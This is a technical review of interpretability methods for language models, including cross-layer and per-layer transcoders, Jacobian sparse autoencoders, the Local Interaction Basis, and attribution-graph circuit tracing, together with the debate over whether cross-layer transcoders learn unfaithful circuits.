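$$z^{\ell} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b^{\ell}\big), \qquad \widehat{\text{MLP}}^{\,m} = \sum_{\ell \le m} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to m} z^{\ell} + c^{m}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream just before the MLP in layer $\ell$. In the French example, one feature reads at layer 5 and has a decoder vector for each of the two MLP outputs. If only layer 5 writes the concept, the feature needs no decoder vector at later layers, because the residual stream carries the concept forward. Allowing decoders at later layers increases the number of decoder matrices in an 18-layer model from 18 to 171, one for each permitted pair of layers.

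This design leaves out attention, because a feature computed from one token's residual stream has no access to what later attention layers will bring in from other tokens. Lindsey and colleagues listed three possible remedies: freezing the attention patterns (as Ameisen and colleagues later did), adding weakly causal crosscoders for attention outputs, or replacing attention layers with interpretable ones.

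### The risk of erasing real steps

Merging layers can also hide steps that the model takes. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 writes "French" in one direction, the MLP in layer 7 reads that direction and writes "French" in a second one, and layer 12 reads only the second. A cross-layer transcoder could represent both writes with one feature that reads at layer 3. The graph would then show an edge from layer 3 to layer 12, with no node at layer 7.

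The feature's decoder vectors would still show a write at layer 7, but not that it depends on the earlier write. If a researcher removed the first direction from the stream at layer 5, the real MLP in layer 7 would have nothing to copy. But the merged feature would still predict the second write, because it took its value at layer 3.

The loss is greater when the missing step involves a different concept, such as "Texas" when a model goes from "Dallas" to "Austin". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* later demonstrated this kind of failure in a toy model with a known mechanism, where cross-layer transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps.

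Lindsey and colleagues warned of this problem, writing that the causal description from a crosscoder "likely differs from that of the underlying model". In their view, each step from neurons to SAE features and then to crosscoders removes accidental details of how a model arranges its circuits, but takes the description further from the model itself. With error terms added, the simplified description can still match the activations at every layer, and they thought it plausible that its clarity would outweigh the drawbacks. However, matching activations does not answer the objection, because in the French example both accounts give the same activations until someone intervenes between layers 3 and 7. They acknowledged that how to validate such graphs was an open question, and left their circuit results for a later update.

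## Training dictionaries for sparse Jacobians

Crosscoders reduce duplicate features, but a graph with few nodes can still have too many edges to follow, as Arora, Wu and colleagues found with their circuits of neurons. SAE training does not limit how many features at one layer influence each feature at the next. Some researchers have therefore trained for sparse connections as well as sparse activity.

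### The Jacobian between features

Take an MLP with one dictionary on its input and another on its output. Let $s_j$ be the activity of input feature $j$, and $t_i$ the activity of output feature $i$. The Jacobian is the table of slopes

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial t_i}{\partial s_j}$$

Each entry is the rate at which output feature $i$ changes as input feature $j$ increases and the other input features stay fixed. Row $i$ therefore lists everything that output feature $i$ depends on. Here are two invented cases, each with three active features on either side of the MLP:

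$$J_{\text{dense}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.3 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{sparse}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The activations are equally sparse in both cases, but the first graph has nine edges and the second has three. The two matrices can describe the same linear layer, because rotating the directions of the three input features turns the first matrix into the second. How dense the connections look therefore depends partly on the dictionary, which training can influence.

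Both matrices have the same sum of squared entries, 2.43, so a penalty on squares would not favour either. The sum of absolute values is 4.5 for the dense matrix and 2.7 for the sparse one, so an L1 penalty favours the sparse one. However, halving every entry of the dense matrix would reduce its sum of absolute values to 2.25 without removing any connections.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for a helpful rotation directly. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so their method gives each layer a new set of axes instead of a large dictionary. It starts at the last layer, where it only finds the principal components of the activations, and works backwards. At each earlier layer, it does the following:

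1. Find the principal components, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. For every data point, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to these directions, and stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix.
3. Rotate the axes onto the right singular vectors of that matrix, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer.
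4. Drop directions with almost no effect and scale the others by the size of their effect.

This method removes directions that vary a lot but have no influence on later layers, which principal component analysis alone would keep. The rotation should also make the connections sparser. Bushnaq and colleagues state that it gives the sparsest possible connections for a single data point, but they have not proved this for a whole dataset.

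To test the method, they ranked the connections between neighbouring layers by integrated gradients and counted how many they had to keep to preserve the model's performance. In all five small image classifiers they trained, the new basis needed fewer connections than principal components at every layer. It also isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, while principal components spread it over several. In five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in every model, but across the MLP in only three.

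The results on language models were weak. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. Their basis had a slight, noisy advantage, which was more consistent on a much smaller model, TinyStories-1M. The first four directions they examined in GPT-2 tracked a token's position in the text, but most others were hard to interpret. They say that being able to remove 90% of GPT-2's connections instead of about 80% would not be good enough. With 768 directions on each side of a layer, removing 90% of the connections would still leave about 59,000.

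They conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models. Superposition may be one reason, because the method allows no more features than dimensions. But the experiments don't isolate this cause, and the rotation may be a poor way to find sparse connections over a whole dataset.

### Jacobian SAEs

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2025), Farnik, Lawson and colleagues pursued the same goal with dictionaries that have many more features than dimensions. They train two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. Both are TopK SAEs with at most $k$ active features per token. To connect the two sets of features, they decode the input features into an approximate input $\hat{x}$, run the original MLP on it, and encode the result with the second SAE. The Jacobian of this whole sequence enters the loss:

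$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs. The second SAE learns to reconstruct the MLP's real output. An earlier version instead trained it on the output the MLP would produce from $\hat{x}$, which made training unstable because every change to the first SAE altered the second one's training data.

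Computing the full Jacobian would be impractical. With 32,000 features on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But at most $k^2$ of a token's entries can be nonzero, for two reasons:

- An output feature outside the top $k$ stays at zero when the input changes slightly, so its whole row is zero.
- If an inactive input feature rises slightly, it is still outside the top $k$, so a TopK step placed before the decoder removes the change. Its whole column is therefore zero. This extra step doesn't alter the activities themselves, because only $k$ input features were active to begin with.

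With $k = 32$, this leaves 1,024 entries out of a billion. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for them, so they don't need a separate backward pass for each output feature:

$$J_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} (e_i \cdot u_\ell)\; \sigma'(z_\ell)\; (r_\ell \cdot d_j)$$

The sum runs over the MLP's neurons. $d_j$ is the decoder vector of the input feature and $r_\ell$ is the direction that neuron $\ell$ reads, so their dot product is the feature's effect on the neuron's input $z_\ell$. The slope $\sigma'(z_\ell)$ converts this into a change in the neuron's output. The neuron writes its output along $u_\ell$, and the output feature reads it with its encoder vector $e_i$.

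On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs with the Jacobian term took 72 minutes on average. One standard SAE took 33 minutes, so the term adds about 9% to the time needed to train two.

### Sparser connections and their cost

Farnik and colleagues measured the share of the $k^2$ Jacobian entries above various small thresholds, averaged over 10 million tokens. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large entries than standard SAEs. The reduction depends on the threshold and on $\lambda$, and they plot it over a range of both. "Sparse" here means that most entries are close to zero, since the method does not make the connections between active features exactly zero.

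Shrinking every entry also lowers an L1 penalty, as in the halved matrix above. To check for this, they compared norms that depend on all the entries with norms that depend mainly on the largest few. Uniform shrinking would lower all of these norms by the same factor. The entries did shrink slightly, but most of the change came from increased sparsity.

With a moderate $\lambda$ of around 0.5, replacing Pythia-410M's activations with Jacobian SAE reconstructions harmed the model's performance only slightly more than using standard SAE reconstructions. When $\lambda$ was above 1, reconstruction got clearly worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Jacobian SAEs scored about as well as standard ones on the fuzzing test of interpretability.

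That test covers only individual features. To examine the connections between them, Farnik and colleagues looked at the 32 feature pairs with the largest average Jacobian entries. They found the pairs generally interpretable but considered the problem subtle and left a proper study to later work. In one pair from Pythia-410M, both features are active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "isn't". This pair is easy to label, but it shows little about what the MLP computes because its two features seem to mean the same thing.

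Stronger evidence comes from a control with randomly initialised transformers. Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison had found earlier that standard SAE features score about as well for interpretability on a random transformer as on a trained one, which casts doubt on what those scores measure. Jacobians, by contrast, were sparser in the trained model, with or without the sparsity penalty, and the penalty made a larger difference there. The penalty therefore seems to use structure the model learned, although the control can't show whether any particular connection is correct.

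### How well a slope predicts larger changes

A Jacobian entry, like any gradient, is only guaranteed to be accurate for small changes. Farnik and colleagues therefore varied one input feature at a time, held the others fixed, and recorded the activity of one output feature. In a sample of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and then jumped to a straight line, and 2% had some other shape.

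They also subtracted 1 from an input feature's activity, a large change given the median activity of 2.5. The Jacobian entry almost exactly predicted the size of the output feature's change for 97.7% of pairs. This figure may overstate the Jacobian's accuracy, because most entries are near zero and many of the correct predictions must be of almost no change.

In most of the failures, the Jacobian entry was near zero but the output feature changed a lot. The input feature was just above the point where the curve jumps, so subtracting 1 from it switched the output feature off. For example, suppose an output feature has an activity of 3 whenever the input feature is above 2, and 0 otherwise. At an input of 2.5 the slope is 0, but lowering the input to 1.5 reduces the activity from 3 to 0. Because the slope is 0, the penalty doesn't count this connection, even though the output depends on it.

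A straight line also describes one feature's effect only while the other features stay fixed. If an output feature computes $s_1 \times s_2$, it is linear in each input separately, but its slope with respect to $s_1$ is $s_2$, which varies with the prompt.

### Comparison with transcoders

A Jacobian SAE keeps the original MLP, so its edges are derivatives through that MLP, evaluated at the reconstructed input. A transcoder replaces the MLP with another network, but the connection strengths between its features depend only on the weights.

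Suppose input feature $j$ affects output feature $i$ through two ReLU neurons:

| | Effect of $j$ on the neuron | Effect of the neuron on $i$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

On a prompt where both neurons are active, the Jacobian entry is 1 − 1 = 0, so the features appear unconnected. On a prompt where only neuron 1 is active, the entry is 1. With transcoders, connection strengths would be the same on both prompts, so the difference would have to appear in which features are active or in the reconstruction error.

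Farnik and colleagues collected statistics suggesting that real entries are more stable than this. For each pair of features in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, they recorded the average size of the entry and its standard deviation over the tokens where both features were active. The median standard deviation was about 38% of the median size, and about 25% in the two smaller models. These ratios are rough because the median pair had both features active on only six tokens in Pythia-410M and on two or three in the others.

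A transcoder feature shows that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, while a Jacobian SAE shows which few input features produced a given output feature. Farnik and colleagues argue that this difference rules out a meaningful numerical comparison of the two methods for now.

Transcoders are more practical for tracing a whole model. Jacobian SAEs cover one MLP at a time, and the 2025 version handles only the older MLP design without gates. Someone could train a pair for every layer and connect the pairs through the residual stream and attention heads, but the penalty would not make those connections sparse.

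Circuit tracing appeared a month later. Ameisen and colleagues cite Jacobian SAEs as a recent way to train dictionaries and the Local Interaction Basis as an alternative to dictionaries, but they use neither. They do compute their edges with a Jacobian, but they hold the MLPs and attention patterns constant. They prune each graph after building it rather than training for few connections, and pruning typically reduces the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

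### Later work on sparse interactions

*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tested Jacobian SAEs independently. Its benchmark ranks the connections between two SAEs by integrated gradients, keeps the top $n$, cuts the rest, and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original predictions. Repeating this for many values of $n$ gives a curve, and the score is the area under it, so a lower score is better. The score also reflects reconstruction quality, because a poor SAE changes the predictions even with every connection in place.

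Fillingham and colleagues used a four-layer model with only 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Compared with standard TopK SAEs, Jacobian SAEs improved the score by 25% and 10% in the two middle MLPs but worsened it by 14% in the last. In the first MLP the score was several times worse, which they attribute to poor tuning, though it was tiny for both methods. The improvement over all four layers was 8.5%, which is modest, particularly since they had tuned the penalty for this benchmark. A sparser Jacobian evidently doesn't guarantee that many connections can be cut without affecting the model's output.

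Fillingham and colleagues also introduced Staircase SAEs, which use shared weights to discourage duplicate features. The SAE at the first position has $n$ features, the SAE at the second has those $n$ plus $n$ new ones, and so on, so a concept that persists through the model can keep the same feature. At any layer, 55% to 75% of the active features came from earlier layers' sets. The team could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across a whole transformer block, but Staircase SAEs work anywhere in the residual stream.

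Whether they make the connections sparser depends on the score. The relative score divides the area under the curve by the number of possible connections, which grows quickly as the dictionaries widen. The table compares Staircase SAEs with standard ones across each transformer block. The second column follows from the sizes of the dictionaries:

| Block | Possible connections | Change in absolute score | Change in relative score |
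|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as many | −7% | −53% |
| 1 | 6 times as many | +65% | −73% |
| 2 | 12 times as many | +107% | −83% |
| 3 | 20 times as many | +126% | −89% |

In the last block, the area more than doubled, but dividing it by 20 times as many connections turned this into an 89% improvement. The headline gain of 63% across transformer blocks therefore comes largely from the larger denominator. The absolute score has the opposite bias, because a wider dictionary extends the curve over more connections and reconstruction error adds to the area all the way along. A fairer comparison would count the connections needed to reach a given accuracy. Staircase SAEs have the better curve at some blocks, but at others the two curves cross.

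On GPT-2 small, the relative improvement was 39%. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 features of each kind, people preferred the standard features 348 times and the Staircase features 342 times, so sharing weights did not seem to make individual features harder to understand.

Another approach trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) first trains a transcoder for every layer, then refines them one at a time from the output backwards, training each to predict the frozen sparse features of the layer above. It works backwards because a layer's features should depend on what later layers use, and the Local Interaction Basis uses the same order for a similar reason. Training the transcoders this way gives neighbouring layers explicit correspondences, but a feature can be predicted accurately and still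 depend on many features in the layer below.

A cheaper estimate of Jacobian sparsity might allow a direct penalty across attention layers too. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026), a paper on translating data between domains, changes a few randomly chosen inputs together and penalises widespread changes in the output. This method runs the network on the original and changed inputs instead of computing the full Jacobian. The number of affected outputs is provably a proxy for the Jacobian's sparsity, although features with sharp thresholds, like those in TopK SAEs, might need a different analysis.

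Other researchers make connections sparse in the language model itself, not only in the dictionary used to describe it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a model further training to make its attention sparse, then builds attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* describes 2025 work that forces most of a model's weights to zero to obtain compact circuits. But the resulting circuits explain the modified model, and the original may have computed the same answers through denser connections.

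## Which earlier problem each choice of the 2025 method answered

The methods that came before circuit tracing differ in their units, in how they get past the MLPs, and in how they treat attention and reconstruction errors. The table compares the main ones with circuit tracing:

| Method | Unit | MLPs | Attention | Errors | Edge | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Heads, neurons or layers | Original, with gradients | Gradients mix where a head looks with what it copies | None, since nothing is rebuilt | Estimated effect on a metric | Pairs of prompts |
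| Othello-GPT circuits | SAE features | Original, with gates frozen | Patterns frozen, scores split separately | Left out | Share of a feature's activity | One position in a game |
| Sparse feature circuits | SAE features | Original, with gradients | Gradients mix where a head looks with what it copies | Nodes with inputs and outputs | Estimated effect on a metric | A set of prompts |
| Transcoder circuits | Transcoder features | Replaced | Patterns frozen | Left out | Activity times a weight | One prompt, plus fixed weights |
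| Linear computation graphs | Transcoder and attention-SAE features | Replaced | Patterns frozen, scores split for chosen heads | Deleted before pruning | Activity times a weight | One prompt, plus fixed weights |
| Jacobian SAEs | SAE features in pairs | Original, with derivatives | Not covered | Left out | Slope | One MLP, one token |
| Circuit tracing | Cross-layer transcoder features | Replaced | Patterns frozen | Nodes with outputs only | Activity times a weight | One prompt, plus fixed weights |

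Circuit tracing is closest to the two other methods that replace the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues write that they build graphs with "essentially the same" logic as Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer transcoders. They also count Ge and colleagues' work among the most similar, because both earlier groups used transcoders and stop-gradients to compute graphs for single prompts and studied weights that don't depend on the prompt. They list four changes: cross-layer features that combine features repeated across layers, a more global pruning algorithm, error nodes, and better tools for viewing the graphs.

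### Transcoders and edges that change with the prompt

In the Othello and Pythia circuits, every edge that crosses an MLP depends on the state of that MLP's neurons, so halving one feature can change another feature's edge. Transcoders solve this by replacing the neurons with features that connect to each other linearly. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose *circuit-tracer* is an open-source library for the 2025 method, contrast the method's exact edges with the rougher estimates from gradient methods. The edges are exact for the network with transcoders in place, which may compute its answers differently from the original network.

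Part of each edge is the same on every prompt. With a cross-layer transcoder, a source feature $s$ writes to several layers before a target feature $t$ reads, so the fixed weight between them is

$$V_{st} = \Big( \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell} \Big) \cdot e_t$$

where $d_s^{\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The stated aim of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* was to understand circuits in general through such weights. That proved difficult with millions of features, because they all share one residual stream and almost any two have some overlap. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest fixed weights led to features with no clear relation to games. In a wider sample, a significant proportion of even the top one in a million positive weights joined features that were never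 active together in about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

To filter it out, they multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies the fixed weight between two features by the source's average activity, weighted by the target's activity. Suppose the target has an activity of 1 on 100 tokens, and the source has an activity of 3 on 50 of them. The weighted average is 1.5, so a fixed weight of 0.2 becomes 0.3. If the source is never active with the target, even a weight of 2 becomes 0. TWERA made the connections of the games feature much easier to interpret, but it handles inhibition badly. A feature that always switches another one off is never active alongside it, so the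 important inhibitory weight between them also becomes 0.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow task worked better. Most of the fixed connections among features active on two-digit additions in Claude 3.5 Haiku made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. For most other behaviours, the researchers found the fixed connections hard to understand and relied on graphs for single prompts. They concede that this falls short of the goal of interpretable connections that hold on every input.

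### Cross-layer decoders and repeated features

Replacing each MLP with its own transcoder still leaves many near-duplicate features. One likely cause is that the residual stream's norm grows exponentially with depth in many models. Normalisation divides the stream by its size, so a concept of size 1 is a tenth of a stream of size 10 but only a fortieth of a stream of size 40. Later layers have to write the concept again to keep it at the same relative strength, and each layer's transcoder needs a separate feature to do this.

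A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature cover all these writes. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. The features' activities and the reconstructed output are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimises

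$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big( c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell} \big)$$

The penalty uses the norm of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than an L1 penalty is. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and $c$ sets how quickly it levels off.

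Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on their 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Haiku. The largest transcoder for each model averaged 88 active features per token on the research model and 235 on Haiku, with normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%.

To see what the cross-layer decoders add, they also trained per-layer transcoders with 10 million features in total. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt's tokens to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. They also scored each graph in two ways. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight on the nodes that matter most for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way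 back to the tokens without starting at an error. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |

Shorter paths probably explain most of the rise in the replacement score. If 78% of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, a path of 3.7 steps keeps $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ of its strength free of errors. With 80% and 2.3 steps, the figure is $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. Both are close to the measured scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. The score therefore improves whenever paths get shorter, whether the transcoder has merged duplicates or skipped steps that the model takes.

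Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later compared the two designs on open models in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025). They report that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores on GPT-2 small, even when the per-layer ones were four times as wide to make the parameter counts roughly equal. The difference was not dramatic, and results on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 were similar.

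They also tried to get the benefit with less compute by using skip transcoders, whose linear path can carry an earlier feature's output forward. These had lower reconstruction error than ordinary per-layer transcoders but no better replacement scores on GPT-2, possibly because the linear path also carries errors forward. On Llama, they gave a modest net advantage. Training GPT-2's skip transcoders further to match the model's predictions reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means more of the influence in the graph was untraceable.

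*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little difference between the two designs when they replaced MLPs in a vision transformer. With either design, performance held up when the replacements were in the late layers and fell when they covered every layer and every token.

For the same number of features, cross-layer transcoders need about L/2 times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders, where L is the number of layers in the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,844 hours. They found that cross-layer transcoders need fewer features than per-layer ones for the same performance, so with equal training compute they did better on some measures and about as well on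 others.

### Error nodes and exact sums

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the research model's MLPs with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easier text would probably give a higher figure. The transcoder's errors compound because each layer receives the imperfect output of the layers before it.

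The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They add back the difference between the MLP's true output and its reconstruction at every layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values in the original run. This model has the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt. Marks and colleagues had kept reconstruction errors in their SAE circuits for the same reason, while the 2024 transcoder graphs left them out.

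After this freezing, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds, and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{T}\, J^{\ell \to t}\, e_t$$

The matrix $J^{\ell \to t}$ adds up every route from layer $\ell$ at the source's token to the target, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. Software computes it with a backward pass through the original model, using stop-gradients to treat the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. One pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports times with per-layer transcoders ranging from seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one.

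Error nodes in an attribution graph have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them, whereas in the Pythia circuits a researcher could see which earlier features affected them. In one example, Haiku refused a request for malware in scrambled letters, such as "SEaRChEs". Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were errors, so researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues likewise report that errors often block the important parts of circuits in open models.

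### Pruning by total influence

Dunefsky and colleagues searched for paths greedily, which can miss many small contributions that add up to a large one. Ge and colleagues pruned during the backward pass but dropped every node that lowered the target. Before removing anything, Ameisen and colleagues compute a measure that accounts for all paths.

They first replace each edge with its absolute value and divide by the total for all edges into the same node. In the resulting matrix $A$, each node's inputs add up to 1. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

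$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The four-node graph used earlier for hierarchical attribution shows the effect. The middle node M received 5 from A and −4.5 from B, and the target T received 0.5 from M and 6 from B:

| Node | Share of M's input | Direct share of T's input | Total influence on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.526 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.474 | 0.923 | 0.96 |
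| M | n/a | 0.077 | 0.08 |

Ordinary attribution ranked A above B because B's two effects partly cancelled. Influence correctly ranks B far higher, since B supplies most of the target. Using absolute values also keeps inhibitory nodes, such as the closing-bracket feature that Ge and colleagues' rule would have removed.

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. The threshold matters a lot for how much a person has to read. For one acronym prompt, the graphs were:

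| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Absolute values have a drawback too. If a feature raises the output by 5 along one path and lowers it by 5 along another, its net effect is zero, but its influence can be large. Influence also can't recover a feature that was inactive because something suppressed it. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers, people then have to include these inactive features and find them by other means, such as comparing a real name with an invented one.

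### Perturbation tests in the original model

A transcoder could match an MLP's output while computing it differently, so Ameisen and colleagues change features and observe the effect in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) turns this possible difference in computation into a general objection to circuit tracing, arguing that tests can't show which of two mechanisms the model uses if both always give the same output in those tests.

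Adding a feature's decoder vector at every layer it writes to could count its effect twice, because the model's layer-2 write, for example, may itself be a cause of its layer-3 write. Circuit Tracing therefore chooses a range of layers, calculates what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, holds them at those values, and lets the later layers respond. It usually changes a group of similar features together, called a supernode, and keeps attention patterns fixed.

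When Haiku computes "36+59=", one group of features represents a number ending in 6. Setting these features to the negative of their usual values suppressed the later features for the last digit and left those for the approximate size mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 for the last digit would have given 92.

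The direct edges in such a test are almost certain to pass because, with attention frozen, changing a source feature changes its target through the same fixed weights that defined the edge. The indirect effects are more informative. If the graph has A activating B and B activating C, then suppressing A in the real model should also weaken C.

Across 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, so the graphs predict fairly well which features affect which. The researchers then compared the effects of the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew considerably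 over further layers, particularly in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation partly causes this, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement model does not.

The case studies are a more lenient test than these averages. The researchers often picked the range of layers with the largest effect, and they sometimes had to push features far beyond their normal values. In the acronym example, reversing the one feature in the "say _A" group had little effect on "DAG", and the effect became clear only at −5 times the feature's original activity. These tests are better evidence for the broad outline of a mechanism than for the strength of any particular edge.

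### The dispute over skipped steps

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders has a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces this path to features in layer 1. Its graph is much less repetitive, but it omits an interaction found in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also has this interaction, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

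*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that training encourages this. Its toy model has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

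and the second combines them as $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$. If both pairs differ, the four values add up to 2 and $i$ is 1. Otherwise they add up to at most 1 and $i$ is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder recovered the real second step, in which a feature reads $e$ to $h$. Erasing $e$ to $h$ between the layers would make the real model always give 0, but the lookup table would still give 1 for those four inputs.

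A reader of the online version suggested testing inputs other than +1 and −1, since a wrong mechanism matters most when it gives wrong predictions on new data. A lookup table for this task adds up four features such as $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ and matches the model on all 16 combinations of +1 and −1. But with $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 0$, the model has $e = 2$ and gives $i = 1$, while every feature in the table is 0.

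The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty. Suppose $c = 1$ and each feature has an activity of 1 and a decoder norm of 1 at each layer it writes to. Two features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$. One feature that writes to both layers has a combined norm of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) = 0.89$. Training therefore favours a single early feature over an early one and a later one, even when the model computes the later one in a separate step.

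The researchers looked for signs of this in language models. In their cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's direct contribution to the output. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily over the layers. Neither result is conclusive, because correctly merging a chain of Copenhagen features would also shift activity to the early layers.

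Gemma has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph had features for words related to selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs, which together produced the answer. The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them negatively changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

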